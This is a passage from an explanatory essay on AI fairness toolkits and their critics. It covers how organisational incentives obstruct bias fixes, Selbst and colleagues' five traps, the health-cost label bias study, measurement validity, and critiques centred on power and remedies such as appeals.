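The analyst may also need to delay a launch. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) summarises studies of AI workplaces that found obstacles to this. Madaio and colleagues found that pressure to ship products quickly discouraged data scientists, engineers and product managers from raising possible ethical problems. Rakova and colleagues described misaligned incentives and a lack of structures for holding anyone accountable. If the analyst's bonus depends on the release date and nobody's depends on the gap, the analyst has a financial reason not to raise the problem.

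To investigate further, the analyst needs data on applicants' sex and race, which the personnel department or a client may control. Some of pymetrics' clients did not allow it to ask applicants for this information. National practice can also limit the available data. One of Deng and colleagues' participants, who worked in Sweden, said that datasets there do not commonly include race.

The gap may come from the label, which in this example records whether experienced recruiters judged past applicants qualified. A data scientist can test another label, such as job performance, only if someone has recorded it. Replacing the old label could also mean telling senior recruiters that their judgments were unreliable. Amsterdam's label, too, came from its staff's opinions.

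Finally, closing the gap may cost money. Suppose the employer can close it with a new model that sends recruiters 490 applications to read instead of 440. The analyst can use the toolkit to show that the gap is smaller, but whoever pays the recruiters has to approve the 11% increase in reading. The lender Upstart and its outside monitor faced a harder version of this choice when they could not agree on how much accuracy the company should give up for a smaller racial gap.

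### "Seeing Like a Toolkit"

Wong and colleagues examined how much toolkits help with problems like these. They searched for AI ethics toolkits in May and June 2021, found 57 candidates and analysed 27 that seemed to be in use. Sixteen came from technology companies. The sample included Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool, as well as checklists, worksheets and cards for group discussion. For each toolkit, the researchers asked how it described ethics, who was supposed to do the work and what that work involved.

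Researchers have found that most toolkits treat ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when the documentation also describes fairness as a social problem. Many toolkits advise users to involve other people, such as customers, community groups or those the system might harm, but few explain how to find these people, how to run the conversation or what to do if they object to the product. One toolkit advises users to be "aware of and accounting for power" when they engage with a community, but includes no method for doing so.

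The toolkits also tend to be written as if whoever spots a problem can get it fixed. The design firm IDEO's ethics cards say that every team member should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" if a feature does not seem human-centred. Deon, a tool for generating ethics checklists, is meant to remind developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". Wong and colleagues doubt that many developers have this influence. A guide from the company integrate.ai is more realistic about authority because it refers stalemates to executives, but this gives the final word to the people responsible for revenue. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, included resources to help staff organise collectively.

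Wong and colleagues think the problem arises partly because a toolkit has to work in many settings, so its makers leave out the details of any particular one. Users then have to supply those details, often without the training to do so. This is consistent with a later count by Mim and colleagues, in which 82% of the projects that analyse models or data named no particular field of use.

Wong and colleagues read the toolkits' materials but did not observe anyone using the toolkits. They chose the 27 for variety, so the findings are not estimates for all toolkits. The criticism also applies to some toolkits more than others. A guide that tells its users to consult the public should, in fairness, explain how to do it. A library that calculates error rates has a much narrower purpose, and the documentation of AI Fairness 360 says that its metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness in every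 situation. Even with good advice on handling workplace politics, a company would still need rules about who can stop a release.

### Can a number help staff raise an issue?

Defenders of toolkits can reply that a junior employee who suspects bias is in a stronger position with a figure to show. A manager can dismiss a vague worry more easily than a table showing that the model rejects qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men.

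Practitioners differ on whether business colleagues can easily understand the toolkits. Three of Pandey's ten Fairlearn users said the toolkit was important because business colleagues without much technical knowledge could use it easily. One said its metrics showed the business what fairness in machine learning consists of. Six of Deng and colleagues' participants praised Fairlearn's dashboard, which displayed results as charts, and one thought leaders would adopt a toolkit only if it came with compelling visualisations. The Fairlearn team had already stopped developing that dashboard by the time the paper appeared. However, a survey respondent complained that most toolkits offer overly complicated metrics that are hard to explain to business colleagues.

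This evidence consists mostly of what practitioners expect or prefer. None of these studies tracked whether a measured gap changed a company's decisions, or compared employees who had such a measurement with employees who did not. The simulated scenario in *Towards Fairness in Practice* comes closest, but its participants did not have to persuade a manager or miss a deadline.

Real cases suggest that fairness measurements help most when someone with authority is already prepared to act on them. In Amsterdam, the official in charge ended the pilot after seeing the results. At Upstart, detailed measurements did not resolve the dispute. If a company's chosen metric shows no gap, a manager can also use that result to dismiss a complaint about the label or about a group that the audit did not cover.

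### Remedies that organisations have tried

The ten newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study in effect received a short training session, which taught them to use the metrics but did not broaden the range of harms they considered. A company that trains its developers only on a toolkit should probably expect the same result.

pymetrics used a stronger remedy by making the four-fifths rule a condition of release, so no individual had to argue for fairness each time. But the company applied the rule to past players, and dozens of positions still showed adverse impact among real applicants. A similar rule for models already in use would require someone to monitor each position and have the power to withdraw a model.

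Outside scrutiny has had mixed results. Upstart's monitor and Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise, but neither could overrule the organisation.

Other proposals have not yet been tested. Wong and colleagues want toolkits to treat ethics as collective action, so that a developer who raises a problem does not have to act alone. Deng and colleagues suggest checklists and warnings that appear when a user makes a common mistake, such as deleting a protected attribute and assuming the model is now fair. Researchers could test the warning with the same tutoring task, by showing it to half of the participants and counting how many in each half then look for proxies.

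## The case that metrics leave out institutions and power

Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed Smart Check before the city had tested it for bias, and most of its objections would have applied to a model with no gaps at all. Researchers have developed a general version of this complaint:

1. Fairness concerns what a whole process does to people, such as whom a court detains or an employer hires, and how it reaches those decisions.
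2. A fairness metric describes a model's outputs, usually with the help of labels and groups that someone has supplied.
3. What happens to people also depends on who chose the label, how staff use the output, whether anyone can appeal, and whether the institution should be making the decision at all.
4. A model can therefore pass a fairness metric while the process around it is unfair.

Some critics add a stronger claim, that work on metrics draws attention away from reforms that would help people more. This claim needs separate evidence because it is about cause and effect.

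### Five traps

Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings, which makes code reusable. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this habit fails for fairness. In their view, fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and calling a model fair on its own is a category error. They describe five traps that follow from this mistake.

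People fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. A pretrial risk score only advises a judge, who then releases or detains the defendant. Suppose a score recommends release for 60% of Black and 60% of white defendants. Rural judges always accept a recommendation to release, while city judges accept it half the time, and no judge releases anyone else. Suppose also that 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants appear before rural judges. The courts then release 54% of white defendants and 36% of Black defendants, even though the score recommends release at the same rate for both groups and each judge applies the same rule to both.

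*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes research finding that risk scores in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black ones, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. A toolkit could detect this gap if the auditor entered the judges' decisions instead of the score's recommendations. Auditors can therefore avoid the framing trap wherever someone keeps records of those decisions.

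The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting other than the one it was designed for. Selbst and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators developed in France that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. Fairness results can also fail to hold in a new setting. Pymetrics' models passed fairness tests on past players, but dozens of positions then showed adverse impact on real applicants.

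In the formalism trap, a formula replaces a social concept. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a definition of "disparate impact" that turned the four-fifths rule into a property of a dataset and dropped the rest of the legal doctrine. Two of the five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write that definition. Selbst and colleagues also point out that an employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is identical, so no measure of outcomes alone can distinguish the two cases. A counterfactual test sometimes can, by checking whether the decision depended on race.

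A new tool can also change the institution that adopts it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians, who were already competing for authority, began to fight over who could run the scanners and who could interpret the images. In sentencing, a risk score addresses only one purpose of punishment, preventing dangerous people from reoffending. Judges who see that score in every case may give less weight to rehabilitation, for which they have no score.

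The solutionism trap is to assume that the solution to a problem must involve technology. A court that wants to detain fewer people before trial could simply presume release for anyone charged with a non-violent crime. An auditor who receives a finished risk score has no reason to compare it with that policy.

These cases support the claim that a good result for the model does not make the process fair, but they do not show that it is a mistake to call a model unfair. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that turned out to be gender-biased, and nobody had to study the whole labour market to recognise the fault.

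### A health score that predicted cost

An auditor can include everyone who acts on a score and still go wrong if the label is wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

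The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score was supposed to identify patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, without using race as an input.

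The score looked fair when judged against cost, its own label. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). Selection rates would not have suggested bias against Black patients either. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records and 17.7% of those automatically put forward, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times the white rate. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have found evidence of adverse impact on white patients.

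The bias appeared when the researchers compared scores with health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. This was because $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs. Obstacles such as transport, work and childcare may keep poorer patients from getting care, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' own biases.

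To find out how much the label mattered, they trained three new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
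| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible, and the models find costly or ill patients similarly well. But changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group.

The study's better-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It measures the size of the problem, but the 26.7% figure, which came from a working model, better indicates what a hospital could achieve with a new label.

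Doctors' judgement made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

The study is the best evidence for the critics' point about labels, since an auditor with only the scores, costs and races of these patients could have found nothing wrong. It is also a success for statistical auditing, because the researchers exposed the bias by comparing groups. The manufacturer confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients after the researchers reported it. At the same score, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the cost label with one that combined cost and health cut the excess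 by 84%, to 7,758. The new label did not address the reasons Black patients received less care.

### Whether a measure captures what it names

Social scientists have long had methods for catching this kind of error. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as health need, from the measurements that stand in for it, such as cost. They recommend testing whether a measure is reliable, giving similar results for similar inputs, and valid, capturing the concept it is meant to measure.

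A small oversight can make a system unreliable. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system totalled a claimant's wages over a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have caught this by moving the window a few days and checking whether the result changed.

Validity has seven aspects in their scheme, and it is always a matter of degree.

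| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | COMPAS counts arrests, which include false ones and miss many crimes |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
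| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Health costs reflect access to care as well as need |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally ill |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Low income usually goes with poor health, but not for students from wealthy families |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools taught to the test when teachers' jobs depended on scores |

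*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also applies the scheme to a newer tool, language models that judge other models' output. Under this scheme, OpenAI's comparison of its stereotype judge with human raters was a test of convergent validity.

Jacobs and Wallach then apply the same questions to fairness. They call it an essentially contested construct, meaning that people have conflicting ideas of it and more data will not make them agree. In their view, the long dispute over COMPAS was about which values to uphold, and arguing in mathematical terms hid that choice from the people it affected most.

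Jacobs and Wallach also think that metrics that compare groups within one system leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers mean by fairness. They cite four accounts of equal opportunity, of which such metrics might capture one or two. This is a serious objection to a certificate that calls a model "fair", but not to a report that its false positive rates are equal. They ask people who measure fairness to state which idea of it they are measuring, not to stop measuring contested concepts.

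### Claims about power

The critics so far object that audits are inaccurate because the auditor measured the wrong decision or used the wrong label. Other critics object to what auditors take for granted when they use metrics, including the groups, the idea of merit, and the decision itself.

*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) begins by criticizing US discrimination law for looking for a blameworthy person and ignoring the social conditions that produced the harm. Hoffmann argues that engineers repeat this pattern when they search for bad data or a bad algorithm. Black women also lost employment cases partly because the law's categories led courts to compare them with Black men or white women, who each had an advantage that Black women lacked.

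Toolkits can respond by comparing groups defined by both race and sex. Hoffmann considers this an improvement but still insufficient, because it treats the categories as facts that existed before anyone built the system. A form that offers only "male" and "female" has already excluded some people from the audit. This criticism is sound, but an auditor needs some categories to find any gap between groups. If landlords treat people differently because they see them as Black, comparing outcomes by race can reveal the effect, even though race is a social category.

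Hoffmann's most concrete objection is that equal error rates can leave unequal harm, because people with money and time are better able to contest a mistake. Suppose a welfare agency wrongly accuses 10% of the honest claimants in each of two groups. Half of those accused in the richer group get the accusation overturned, but only a tenth in the poorer group do. The false positive rates are equal, but 5% of honest claimants in the richer group and 9% in the poorer group are left with a false accusation.

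In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) criticize common definitions of fairness for relying on merit. These definitions forbid treating people with the same merit differently, which makes inequality acceptable whenever merit explains it. They also cover only what happens inside the algorithm, and only differences between groups, not within them.

Suppose a university awards 100 scholarships to the applicants it expects to get the best grades. Under its old, crude method, 60 scholarships go to pupils from well-funded schools. A new model predicts grades perfectly, and 80 go to those pupils because their schools prepared them better. The model is fair by this definition because nobody loses a place to someone with lower expected grades, yet the gap between rich and poor schools has grown.

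Kasy and Abebe propose two other questions: how an algorithm changes inequality, and how it changes the distribution of power. In a later presentation, *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making* (Abebe and Kasy, 2021), they ask who has the power to pick the algorithm's objective, the quantity it tries to maximise. In 2020, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri similarly urged people to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is fair. A tenant-screening tool could treat every racial group alike and still give landlords more power, because they would know much more about tenants than tenants know about them.

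Other critics fear that correcting bias makes people forget to ask whether a system should exist. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2018 that improving face recognition for women of colour could amount to perfecting a surveillance tool. In *A Mulching Proposal*, a satirical paper from 2019, Os Keyes and colleagues imagined an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food. They audited it, found that it selected some groups more than others, and corrected the imbalance.

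The satire shows that equal treatment cannot justify a monstrous purpose, but no toolkit maker has denied this. It is harder to establish whether audits distract people. Narayanan offers the hiring industry as evidence. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added glasses or a bookshelf.

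Narayanan calls the bias audit of hiring software "a bandage for a bandage", because the software hides that employers do not know how to choose people, and the audit then patches the software. These tools are also concentrated in lower-paid work, such as shops and call centres. An audit of one tool cannot reveal this unequal burden, because everyone in the data had to face that tool.

Hoffmann (2020) makes a related criticism, that promises of inclusion let companies vow to do better without threatening their business. But Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms. Vendors have clearly used bias audits for publicity, but that doesn't show that employers would have abandoned the products without the audits. In Amsterdam, bias measurements helped end the project.

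### Replies from the defenders of measurement

Toolkit makers have acknowledged many of these limits. Microsoft's white paper on Fairlearn states that no software tool will "solve" fairness and that nobody can fully remove bias from a system. Hanna Wallach, who wrote *Measurement and Fairness* with Jacobs, also co-wrote the white paper. These acknowledgments answer the charge that toolkit makers are naive, but warnings in the documentation do little for a developer who copies a metric from a tutorial, as most participants did when researchers watched them work.

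A stronger reply compares algorithms with the people they assist or replace. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can look up what a developer trained a model to predict and rerun the model with a changed input. But nobody can rerun a manager's decision, and the manager may not know the real reasons for it. Narayanan, though critical of fairness metrics, agrees that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in many scattered human decisions.

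The health score study, which Mullainathan also worked on, illustrates the advantage. He and his colleagues could trace the bias to its cause because they had the score's inputs, outputs and objective. They noted that outsiders rarely get this access. The advantage therefore disappears when a vendor keeps its model and records secret.

Measurement can also serve as diagnosis. In a 2020 paper on computing and social change, Rediet Abebe (Kasy's co-author) and other colleagues wrote that computing can help people measure a social problem without solving it. In their textbook on fairness, Narayanan and his co-authors likewise treat metrics as diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory process, and never as constraints for a model to satisfy. On this view, a gap is a reason to investigate, and adjusting the model to close it may remove the warning while leaving the cause in place.

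Richer metrics can bring some consequences back in. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, built a toolkit that asks users six questions before it computes anything:

1. How much does the decision-maker gain or lose from each outcome?
2. How much do the people affected gain or lose?
3. Which groups should the audit compare?
4. Which people in those groups have an equal moral claim, for instance only those who would repay a loan?
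5. Should the goal be equality or something else, such as the best result for the worst-off group?
6. How much should the decision-maker give up for fairness?

In their COMPAS example, the fairness score is the difference between the average benefit or harm to Black and white defendants, with a minus sign so that zero is the best score. The same method can answer part of Hoffmann's objection about appeals. Suppose an auditor counts a false accusation that stands as a harm of 10 and one that the claimant overturns as a harm of 2. The average harm to honest claimants is 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.6 in the richer group and 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.92 in the poorer one. The fairness score is therefore −0.32, although both groups have the same false positive rate.

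Someone still has to choose the 10 and the 2, and a welfare agency may choose differently from the people it accuses. Hertweck and colleagues want audit reports to state and justify these choices so that others can challenge them. They also warn that no bias audit could make COMPAS fair, because a score cannot fix the racism in the US criminal justice system.

They cite Ben Green for the deeper reforms they think necessary. Green proposes looking beyond the model when fairness metrics conflict. Policymakers can reduce the inequality that makes base rates differ, or change the decision so that a high score does less harm. In the earlier sentencing example, if a high score added one month instead of 12, the average racial gap among defendants who do not reoffend would shrink from about two and a half months to about six days, with the same model and error rates.

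### What a perfect audit would leave open

An audit with none of the usual gaps in its data would include the final decisions as well as the scores, several well-tested labels, the results of appeals, and large groups of people who had described themselves in their own words. It would have revealed the pattern among Kentucky's judges, the error in the health score and the unequal chances of a successful appeal. Missing these problems is a common limit of current practice, and metrics can help expose all three.

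The audit still could not determine which idea of fairness to adopt, or how much inequality an organisation has a duty to correct. Narayanan gives the example of Amazon's same-day delivery, where the company said it had chosen areas by cost and efficiency. Auditors can measure the racial gap with a metric, but people disagree about how far a retailer must make up for centuries of segregation. Narayanan thinks the public should settle this through democratic politics, and that a criterion it rejects will meet fierce resistance however well scholars defend it.

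An audit by metrics cannot establish that an institution has the right to make a decision. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Readers could still object to jailing people for crimes those people have not committed. This is a limit in principle, since it would remain even if every group had identical error rates.

Quantitative evidence can inform even the question of whether an institution should make a decision at all. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending different lengths of time in jail. According to Narayanan, they concluded that even a short detention does such grave harm that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Their challenge to detention depends on accepting that the two harms can be weighed in this way. Most fairness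 metrics take the decision as given, because they are calculated from records of decisions that an institution has already chosen to make.

### What critics would add, and whether it works

Selbst and colleagues propose that developers consider the five traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is appropriate at all. They suggest working with advocacy groups and the people a system will affect, and warn that designers tend to listen to groups they already know.

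In *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice*, Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025) tried to put such advice into a form companies could use. Academics in the UK and an AI company in Italy spent about a year and a half on a web tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, aimed mainly at product managers. The academics proposed guidance on involving affected people, which the act does not explicitly require, and on complaint mechanisms. Hollanek and colleagues offer their collaboration as a model for other teams. Their careful design process does not show that companies will follow the guidance, and they cite research that companies rarely use ethics toolkits.

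People who participate also need some power over the outcome. Amsterdam's Participation Council could change details of Smart Check but not stop it, so the case does not show what would happen if affected people had a veto.

An organisation writes an impact assessment to set out a system's likely effects before using it. Selbst and colleagues would add pilot studies, for instance to learn whether judges follow a risk score, and publish any unresolved traps as limits of the work. A pilot at least produces evidence, whereas a written assessment can become paperwork. Narayanan is unsure whether the AI Act will bring real accountability or "compliance theater".

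The case for a right to contest decisions is stronger, because the lack of one has done documented harm. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, with no chance to appeal, as in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. Narayanan finds that organisations fix statistical gaps more readily than they add explanations and appeals, which require staff and so reduce the savings from automation. Vendors sell products as fully automated, then point to fine print saying that a person must make the final decision.

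Critics prefer appeals as a remedy, but those harms are not evidence of which kind of appeal works. If only confident or well-advised people complain, an appeals office could correct many errors and still widen the gap between groups. An agency could check for this with a fairness metric, by reinvestigating a random sample of uncontested decisions and counting the errors in each group.

The last proposal is the power to refuse a system altogether. Selbst and colleagues think shelving a project is sometimes right, but they also ask developers to compare a model with the existing human process. Refusal leaves that process in place, and in Amsterdam that meant going back to biased caseworkers.
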